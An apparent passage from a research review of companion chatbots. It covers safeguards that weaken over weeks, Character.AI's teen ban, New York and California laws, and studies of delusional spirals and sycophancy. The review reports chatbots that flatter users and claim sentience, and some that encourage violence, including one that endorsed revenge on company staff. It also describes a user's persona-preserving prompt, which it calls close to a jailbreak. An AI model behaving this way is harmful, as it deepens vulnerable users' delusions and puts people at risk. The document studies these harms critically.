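Only the GPT-4.1 experiment followed the same people over time. When they described distress with an external cause, the estimated probability that the chatbot would ask a follow-up question fell by 6.5 percentage points a week. When the distress had an internal cause, it fell by 8.3 points a week, or about 25 points between the first week and the fourth. For the same kind of distress, the estimated probability that the chatbot would push back, set a boundary or refer the person elsewhere rose by 3.7 points a week.

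Chu and colleagues attributed 55% of that last category's growth across all messages to boundary-setting, 37% to referral and only 8% to substantive disagreement with the user. These shares are rough because the first week contained only 21 such replies.

The mix of vulnerable and ordinary messages hardly changed over the four weeks, so a shift towards more distressing subjects doesn't explain the result. The decline in questions is more certain for distress with an outside cause than for distress from within. For distress from within, a simpler analysis of the raw frequencies also found a decline, but it was not statistically significant.

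Chu and colleagues interpret the shift toward fewer questions and more referrals as gradual disengagement from distressed users, but it could equally be a partial strengthening of the safeguards. Asking fewer questions makes it harder to find out whether someone is in immediate danger, but more referrals direct more people to help. A chatbot with memory may also need to ask less in week four because the user has already told it about problems such as a difficult boss.

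The study did not measure unsafe replies, and most of the distress it recorded was far from a suicidal crisis. It also had no comparison group without memory, so the change in the chatbot's replies could be due to memory or to a change in how people wrote within each category. The study does establish that a chatbot's treatment of distressed users can change over a few weeks. It did not track Character.AI or Replika users from week to week, so it can't show whether the same happens on those platforms.

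Chu and colleagues found some worrying differences between groups of users, but they treat these results as exploratory because some of the groups were very small. When distress had an outside cause, GPT-4.1 was 27 percentage points less likely to ask a follow-up question if the user had high scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness. By contrast, when the distress came from within, Replika tended to ask such users more questions and agree less with their beliefs.

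### Character.AI's changes

Character.AI announced its first major changes in October 2024, as Megan Garcia's lawsuit became public. It said that certain phrases about suicide or self-harm would trigger a pop-up with a helpline, and that users would be notified after an hour-long session. Like the helpline banner on Claude's website, the pop-up doesn't depend on the chatbot's reply, so the chatbot could stay in character while the user sees the number. Someone who only hints at suicide may not trigger it. In December 2024 the company added a separate, more restricted model for teenagers, and in March 2025 it began showing parents how much time their children spent on the platform and with which characters.

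On 29 October 2025 Character.AI went further and announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and gradually lower that limit. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making stories and videos with characters. The company said it had received questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even if its content controls worked perfectly. It is unusual for a developer to take such questions seriously, since they concern harm from the relationship itself and not only from bad replies.

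The ban depends on an age-assurance system that Character.AI introduced to identify users under 18. Liao and colleagues ran their audit in mid-2026, after the ban, with simulated users aged 13 and 17. A real 13-year-old should not have been able to have those conversations unless the system mistook her for an adult. The audit therefore suggests what a misidentified child would encounter, but it does not show how many children get through. Adults can still use open-ended chat, and the same audit found its safeguards very weak.

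### Legal duties in New York and California

Liao and colleagues write that no mandatory safety standards exist specifically for companion chatbots. That is too strong, because two American states passed companion laws in 2025. New York's took effect on 5 November 2025, and California's, Senate Bill 243, on 1 January 2026. As enacted, they impose these duties:

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
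| Crisis | Make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and refer the user to a crisis service | Maintain and publish a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, including referral to a crisis service |
| Duration | Tell users that the companion is not human at the start of an interaction (at most once a day) and every three hours if it continues | Remind users known to be minors every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human |
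| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | An injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

The three-hour rule addresses long sessions but not long relationships. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites average use of more than an hour a day on Character.AI. Someone who talks to a companion for an hour every evening for a year would never reach the three-hour reminder.

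The reminders may also do little for people who are already attached, since most of them know that they are talking to a machine. Namvarpour and colleagues analysed Reddit posts that a classifier had judged likely to be by teenagers, and found that some posters felt guilt, grief or obligation towards the chatbot despite knowing this.

The crisis duties apply however long someone has used a chatbot, but neither law requires a company to test whether its protocol still works after months of conversation. From July 2027, California will require each operator to report annually how many crisis referrals it has made. Like OpenAI's count of referrals in the Raine case, these totals can't show whether referrals became less likely over time.

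### Comfort, and the harm of sudden limits

Many people value these relationships, and some believe that a companion saved their lives. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika for at least a month. Thirty of them (3%) said, unprompted, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide.

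The study had no comparison group and could not include anyone who had stopped using the app or died, so it can't show how many deaths Replika prevented or caused. But thirty unprompted accounts are hard to dismiss, particularly from people who may have had nobody else to talk to at the time. They are also compatible with the audits, because a companion could help someone through a night by keeping them company and still be bad at referring them to a crisis service. The survey dates from 2021, when Replika was a much simpler product, so it is weak evidence about the current one.

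The posts that Namvarpour and colleagues collected describe comfort, recognition and a place to rehearse difficult conversations, as well as dependence and neglected schoolwork. They can't show whether benefits or harms are more common, because the researchers searched specifically for signs of overreliance. Pang and colleagues interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with chatbots and concluded that the chatbot tends to amplify a person's existing state, for better or worse. If that is right, an average across all users would hide most of the benefit and harm. But all the interviewees were still in these relationships, so the study probably missed some of the people most hurt by one.

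Users' attachment also makes it risky to tighten safeguards. In February 2023 Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play. Pang and colleagues recount that users described grief like that of losing a human partner, and that moderators of a Replika forum pinned suicide hotlines to the top of the page. The change may have been reasonable, but some users felt that someone they loved had changed overnight. The company later restored the feature for existing users.

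Companion chatbots can deepen users' reliance on them by making promises they can't guarantee. One woman told Pang and colleagues that she had feared losing her AI partner of four months to new platform rules. The chatbot had reassured her, "As you exist, so do I commit myself." Only the company could keep that promise, because it can withdraw the model, change its rules or close. A safer reply would have acknowledged this and asked who else she could turn to if the chatbot disappeared.

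Character.AI's four-week phase-out gave its teenage users more warning than Replika gave its users. A gradual limit seems likely to be less painful than a sudden one, but it exposes people for longer to the conversations the company has decided to stop. If a user is in acute danger, a platform could stop the character's harmful behaviour immediately but keep its name, history and tone, so that the user doesn't lose the relationship at the same time.

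## How users and chatbots change each other

In most experiments on length and memory, the user's messages come from a script or an old log, so nobody reacts to the chatbot's replies. In a real relationship, both sides respond. Co-drift is the gradual change in what the user and the chatbot each treat as normal as they adapt to each other.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot about a pattern he has noticed in prime numbers. The chatbot matches his excitement and replies that the pattern looks original. He takes this as a second opinion, and in his next message he calls the pattern his theorem. The chatbot's next reply builds on both his claim and its own earlier praise, which are now part of the conversation. After fifty exchanges he may be writing to universities about his discovery, although no single message went much further than the one before.

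Starting a new chat with memory off undoes all the changes in the chatbot, but users keep their new beliefs and habits after they close the app.

Co-drift can also do harm when a chatbot's safeguards don't erode, because a chatbot that never becomes more agreeable can still go along with a user's escalating claims.

### Theories of the loop

The best-known account, *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025), takes its name from the psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. In this account, the chatbot is sycophantic and adapts to what the user reveals, while the user prefers information that supports existing beliefs and tends to attribute human qualities to machines. People with psychosis also tend to reach firm conclusions from little evidence, and isolated people have fewer friends to contradict them. The chatbot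 repeats the user's own interpretation in more persuasive words, and it seems to come from an impartial outsider.

To test the idea, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations of ten turns about a worrying event at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personas, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. But no human took part, and the researchers had told the chatbot which persona to adopt, so the simulation mainly shows that this can happen between two copies of a language model. Two of the researchers have seen similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis or mania at UK clinics. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative and say nobody knows how common the loop is.

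Researchers also describe a slower loop, in which training on users' ratings makes models more agreeable, as it did with the April 2025 update that OpenAI withdrew, and users then spend more time with those models.

Wei (2026) proposed eight forms of drift. According to *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026), they include conversational, epistemic, autonomy, reality-testing and relational drift. Relational drift is a chatbot's gradual move into more intimate roles, such as confidante or quasi-therapist. The forms may compound one another. The vocabulary is useful, but naming the forms doesn't show that they are separate processes or that one leads to another.

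*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) distinguishes epistemic drift, the development of unusual beliefs, from existential drift, a withdrawal from the world a person shares with others into a private one. A person could hold one odd belief about physics and otherwise live normally. Researchers who count false statements in chat logs would notice that belief, but they would miss someone who had stopped living among other people without writing anything plainly false.

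### A mathematical model of belief spiralling

A common assumption is that only gullible or ill people spiral. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a model in which the user reasons perfectly from what she believes about the chatbot. A Bayesian is someone who updates beliefs by the rules of probability. The user wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which in the model they are. Each round goes as follows:

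1. She states an opinion. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two facts from the world. Each points towards danger with a probability of 40%, because vaccines are safe. If they were dangerous, the probability would be 60%.
3. With probability *π* the chatbot replies sycophantically, by claiming whatever best supports her stated opinion, true or not. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
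4. She updates her belief, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

If *p* is her belief that vaccines are dangerous, a reply that points towards danger changes it to

0.6*p* / (0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*))

If she starts at 0.50, one such reply raises her belief in the danger to 0.60, and a second raises it to 0.69. Once she has received twelve more replies supporting the danger than opposing it, her belief exceeds 0.99, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral.

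The loop arises because her belief also determines what she says next, and therefore what a sycophantic chatbot tells her. If half of the replies are sycophantic, the chance that the next one points towards danger is 0.5*p* + 0.5 × 0.4. This is 45% at the start, so the next reply is slightly more likely to point towards the truth. The chance rises to 50% after one reply that points towards danger and to about 55% after two, at which point the next reply is more likely to point towards danger.

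Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, catastrophic spirals almost never happened. They were significantly more common when only 10% of replies were sycophantic. When all replies were sycophantic, half of the simulated users ended up convinced of the falsehood. A chatbot that made random false claims also misled some users, but fewer, because its errors didn't follow the user's opinion.

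The researchers then tried two remedies. They restricted the chatbot to true facts, which reduced spirals but didn't prevent them, since it could still choose the facts that suited her. They also made the user suspect that the chatbot might be sycophantic and let her estimate how much. This helped more when the flattery was heavy enough to notice, but spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10–50% of replies were sycophantic. A sycophantic chatbot that told the truth did more damage to this wary user than one that lied, probably because selective truths are harder to detect. Similarly, in two real cases, Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, both began to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling.

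In this model, the chatbot's *π* stays the same in every round and the chatbot doesn't imitate its earlier replies, so the spiral comes entirely from changes in the user. The model therefore supports the claim that constant sycophancy can cause accumulating harm, but provides no evidence on whether safeguards weaken.

Its user is also unusual because she has no friends, doctors or newspapers to consult, and each reply moves her as much as the last. A stubborn person who discounts what a chatbot says could resist it better than a perfect reasoner who trusts it. Chandra and colleagues therefore aren't quite right to regard a perfect reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist.

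### The logs of 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a study from March 2026, contains the largest body of evidence on real spirals. It covers 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm. Some answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. About four fifths of the chats were with GPT-4o.

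The team read samples of the logs and developed 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a user's belief in a delusion or a chatbot's claim to be sentient. Gemini 3 Flash applied the codes to every message, using the previous three as context. On a sample of 560 messages, it agreed with the majority of human annotators 77.9% of the time (Cohen's κ 0.566). Agreement varied greatly between codes and was barely better than chance for chatbots' false claims about their abilities.

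More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained at least one marker of sycophancy, or more than 70% when each participant is given equal weight. One marker, summarising what the user has just said, appeared in 36.3% of chatbot messages, though good listeners do this too. Another, attributing grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, appeared in 37.5% and is much harder to defend. The chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of their messages, and users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs.

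Several users' histories resemble the loop that Dohnány and colleagues describe. One person writing a screenplay grew attached to a recurring character, had the chatbot play it, and fell in love after it produced love letters. Another asked for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with one of the chatbot's characters. A third showed the chatbot articles and accounts from acquaintances that contradicted its claims about AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence from outside the loop and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something suppressed.

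Users also carried the drift from one chat to the next. One user asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite its safeguards, then pasted it into successive conversations, revising it along the way. The message served as a makeshift memory. It was also close to a jailbreak, although the user apparently wanted to keep a companion.

#### Replies to suicidal and violent thoughts

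The researchers checked by hand every message that Gemini had marked as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 and 82 of them:

| Chatbot's reply | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

(One passage in the study gives 17% for the last figure, but its introduction and its chart both give a third.)

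The replies to suicidal thoughts were often caring, but they discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only slightly more than half of cases. The replies to violent thoughts were much worse. Delusions may explain part of the difference. One man believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and wrote that he would kill its staff. The chatbot had accepted his story, in which his anger made sense. It suggested that he first try to bring her back, and endorsed revenge if he still wanted it afterwards. These percentages combine early and late messages, so they can't show whether the replies got worse over time.

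#### Does affection lengthen conversations?

After a message in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages. The researchers suggest that such messages could prolong conversations or result from long ones, and that safeguards against them may weaken over many turns.

The regression behind this result can't distinguish between these explanations. It predicts how many messages remain after a given message, controlling for how far through the conversation it comes. But the number remaining after a message halfway through is always half the total, so the result shows little more than that romantic messages occur in long conversations. It is equally consistent with a third explanation, that lonely users both write more and express more affection.

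When a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do the same within the next three messages were 7.4 times the usual, and the odds that it would claim to be sentient were 3.9 times the usual. This is good evidence that the chatbots quickly followed their users' lead. It doesn't show who started most of the romances, or whether the chatbots would have responded less warmly to the same declaration at the beginning.

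The conversations did not get steadily longer. Of the 14 people who had more than one conversation, 12 had their longest in the first half of their history, including four who had it in the first 6%.

The sample limits these findings. The team excluded logs with no sign of delusion, so every participant showed some. Two people account for almost half of the messages. Without logs from equally heavy users who stayed well, nobody can tell which chatbot behaviours distinguish the harmful conversations. Constant flattery, for example, might be just as common in the chats of people who came to no harm.

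### Who influences whom

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to work out the direction of influence between users and chatbots, apparently using the same 19 people's logs. They classified each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, and found that 28.6% of the chatbots' messages did, compared with 15.3% of the users'.

Mehta and colleagues' statistical model predicts the next message from earlier ones along four paths: user to chatbot, chatbot to user, and each party to its own later messages. Each delusional message makes further ones more likely. This effect fades as the conversation continues, but the effects of messages in quick succession add up. When the researchers removed the path from chatbot to user, the model fitted the data far worse. The chatbot's messages therefore helped to predict the user's, even after accounting for the user's own earlier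 messages.

| Path | Messages until a push has half faded | Average multiplication of the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 0.46 | 1.3 |
| Chatbot to user | 0.81 | 1.5 |
| User to own later messages | 2.40 | 1.5 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 2.52 | 3.0 |

(To give a sense of scale, tripling the odds raises a 10% chance to 25%.)

A delusional message from the user had by far the strongest immediate effect, but the effect soon faded. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's influence on the user lasts longer, but this is true only by comparison, since half of it had gone before the user's second message. The clearest result is the chatbot's influence on its own later messages, which was the largest on average and remained detectable for 17 messages. People seem to start the delusional episodes, and the chatbot keeps them going. This fits the experiments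 in which models imitated their own earlier replies, and it makes the recovery tests that OpenAI and Anthropic already run more important.

Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that prediction does not prove causation. A user may hint at a belief for several messages, then repeat it after the chatbot states it plainly. The chatbot's message would then predict the user's, even though the user already held the belief. A night without sleep could also make a user more delusional over several hours, and the chatbot's replies would become more delusional in response.

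The flywheel may be partly an artefact of how the messages were labelled. The model that labelled each message was also given the three before it, so one delusional passage could affect the labels of the next few messages. A conversation that stays on one subject would have a similar effect. Mehta and colleagues also modelled only endorsements of delusions, so the results don't show whether a correction from the chatbot would have led the user away from the delusion.

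### From practical help to emotional reliance

Most co-drift is probably much less dramatic. In a six-month study, Vecchione and colleagues interviewed 18 people in the United States who already used general-purpose chatbots at least weekly for emotional support. Eight of them also kept a diary for four weeks.

Most participants had started with practical tasks, such as work, school assignments or planning. Over time they began to ask about relationships, then to vent, reflect or even diagnose themselves. They often didn't notice the change while it was happening. One participant couldn't remember how it had begun, and noticed it only when they wondered "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" People who noticed rarely stopped using the chatbot. More often they kept using it but felt ambivalent about it.

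The chatbot's manner only partly explains why people rely on it. Participants had lost insurance, faced long waits for therapy or moved away from friends. One couldn't pay $200 for therapy and found even a discounted service too expensive. Others didn't want to burden people who had troubles of their own. For most, the chatbot filled gaps in their support rather than replacing it. Someone who has just lost a therapist may rely more on a chatbot even if its replies are no warmer than before. A researcher who saw only the logs could mistake this for an effect of the chatbot.

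The interviews are good evidence that this gradual shift happens and that people can miss it. They can't show how often it happens, because the study recruited only people who were already using chatbots emotionally. Long-term users who had only asked for practical help would not have qualified. Much of the change also took place before the study began, so the evidence for it depends on participants' memories.

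### Randomized experiments over several weeks

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week randomized experiment on whether a chatbot's behaviour changes people. The researchers assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. All three chatbots used GPT-4o with different instructions. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose these topics because uncritical support could be harmful.

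The main comparison is between the sycophantic and neutral chatbots. Cohen's *d* expresses a difference as a fraction of the usual spread between people, and 0.2 is conventionally small:

| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the chatbot for advice | Smaller by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with real social interactions | 5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7 | 0.20 |
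| Time spent with other people | No clear difference | −0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No clear difference | −0.08 |
| Intellectual humility | No clear difference | 0.01 |

The sycophantic chatbot therefore made people slightly less satisfied with their social lives without making them withdraw. Satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, one of many the researchers measured, so this result needs replication more than the result on advice does. It is also unclear from the two averages whether satisfaction fell in one group or rose in the other.

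In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot expected that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them (*d* = 0.18), and felt less need to discuss the problem further (*d* = 0.26). When another 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to choose it because they felt it understood them best, not because its advice was more useful.

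Over the three weeks, people felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic one. The researchers wiped the chat history after every conversation, so the chatbot couldn't have adapted to anyone from one session to the next. The change must have come from the participants, who may have grown used to the chatbot or learned to write to it in ways that got better replies. This result is relevant to co-drift because it shows that a relationship can deepen on the human side alone.

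The chatbots' effects on mood and well-being were less clear. Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in emotional well-being between the three styles, and cite three other longitudinal studies as consistent with this, including *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (2025). Dohnány and colleagues, however, cite studies from OpenAI and MIT that associated heavy use with more loneliness, isolation and emotional dependence, driven by a subset of the most isolated participants. These findings can all be true, because researchers can assign a chatbot's style at random, but people largely decide for themselves how much to use it, and lonely people may use it more.

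The experiment also lasted only three weeks, while most of the people in the 19 logs whose dates are known had used chatbots for more than a year. It can't show whether small effects grow, level off or disappear over that longer period, or what happens when the chatbot remembers the user. It did not find that the effects were concentrated among people with weak social ties, but it did not study severe harm, which might still be concentrated among them.

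### What would show the whole loop

Experiments have shown that chatbots can change users and that longer histories can change chatbots, but they involved different people and different behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues changed the chatbot, and users' attitudes shifted slightly. When Moore and colleagues lengthened the history, GPT-5.4 became more likely to endorse delusions. No one has yet followed an effect from the chatbot to a person and back to the chatbot. It isn't safe to assume that the two effects form a loop, especially since chatbots don't always drift closer to their users. In the four-week experiment that Chu and colleagues analysed, GPT-4.1 became more likely to set boundaries with distressed users or refer them elsewhere.

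Mehta and colleagues point out that the most direct experiment would be unethical because it would mean trying to induce delusions. Researchers could still use milder designs to test whether chatbots and users influence each other. For example, after an experiment like the one by Ibrahim and colleagues, they could take the first message each person wrote in the final session and send it to one fixed model with no conversation history. If messages from people who had used the sycophantic chatbot drew more agreement than messages from the neutral group on the same topics, the first chatbot would have changed its users in a way that changed the next chatbot's replies.

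To study severe cases, a developer could release a less sycophantic model first to a random half of its heaviest users, then compare what both groups write over the following months. If the messages of users with the new model became less delusional than those of the other group, the old model had been helping to sustain the delusions. The other group would keep the existing model during the experiment, so nobody would be exposed to a new risk, but the experiment would have to end early if the benefit became obvious.

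The researchers would also need to interview the users or people close to them, because a user whose new chatbot disagrees with a belief may give up the belief, or may stop mentioning it to that chatbot and discuss it with another.
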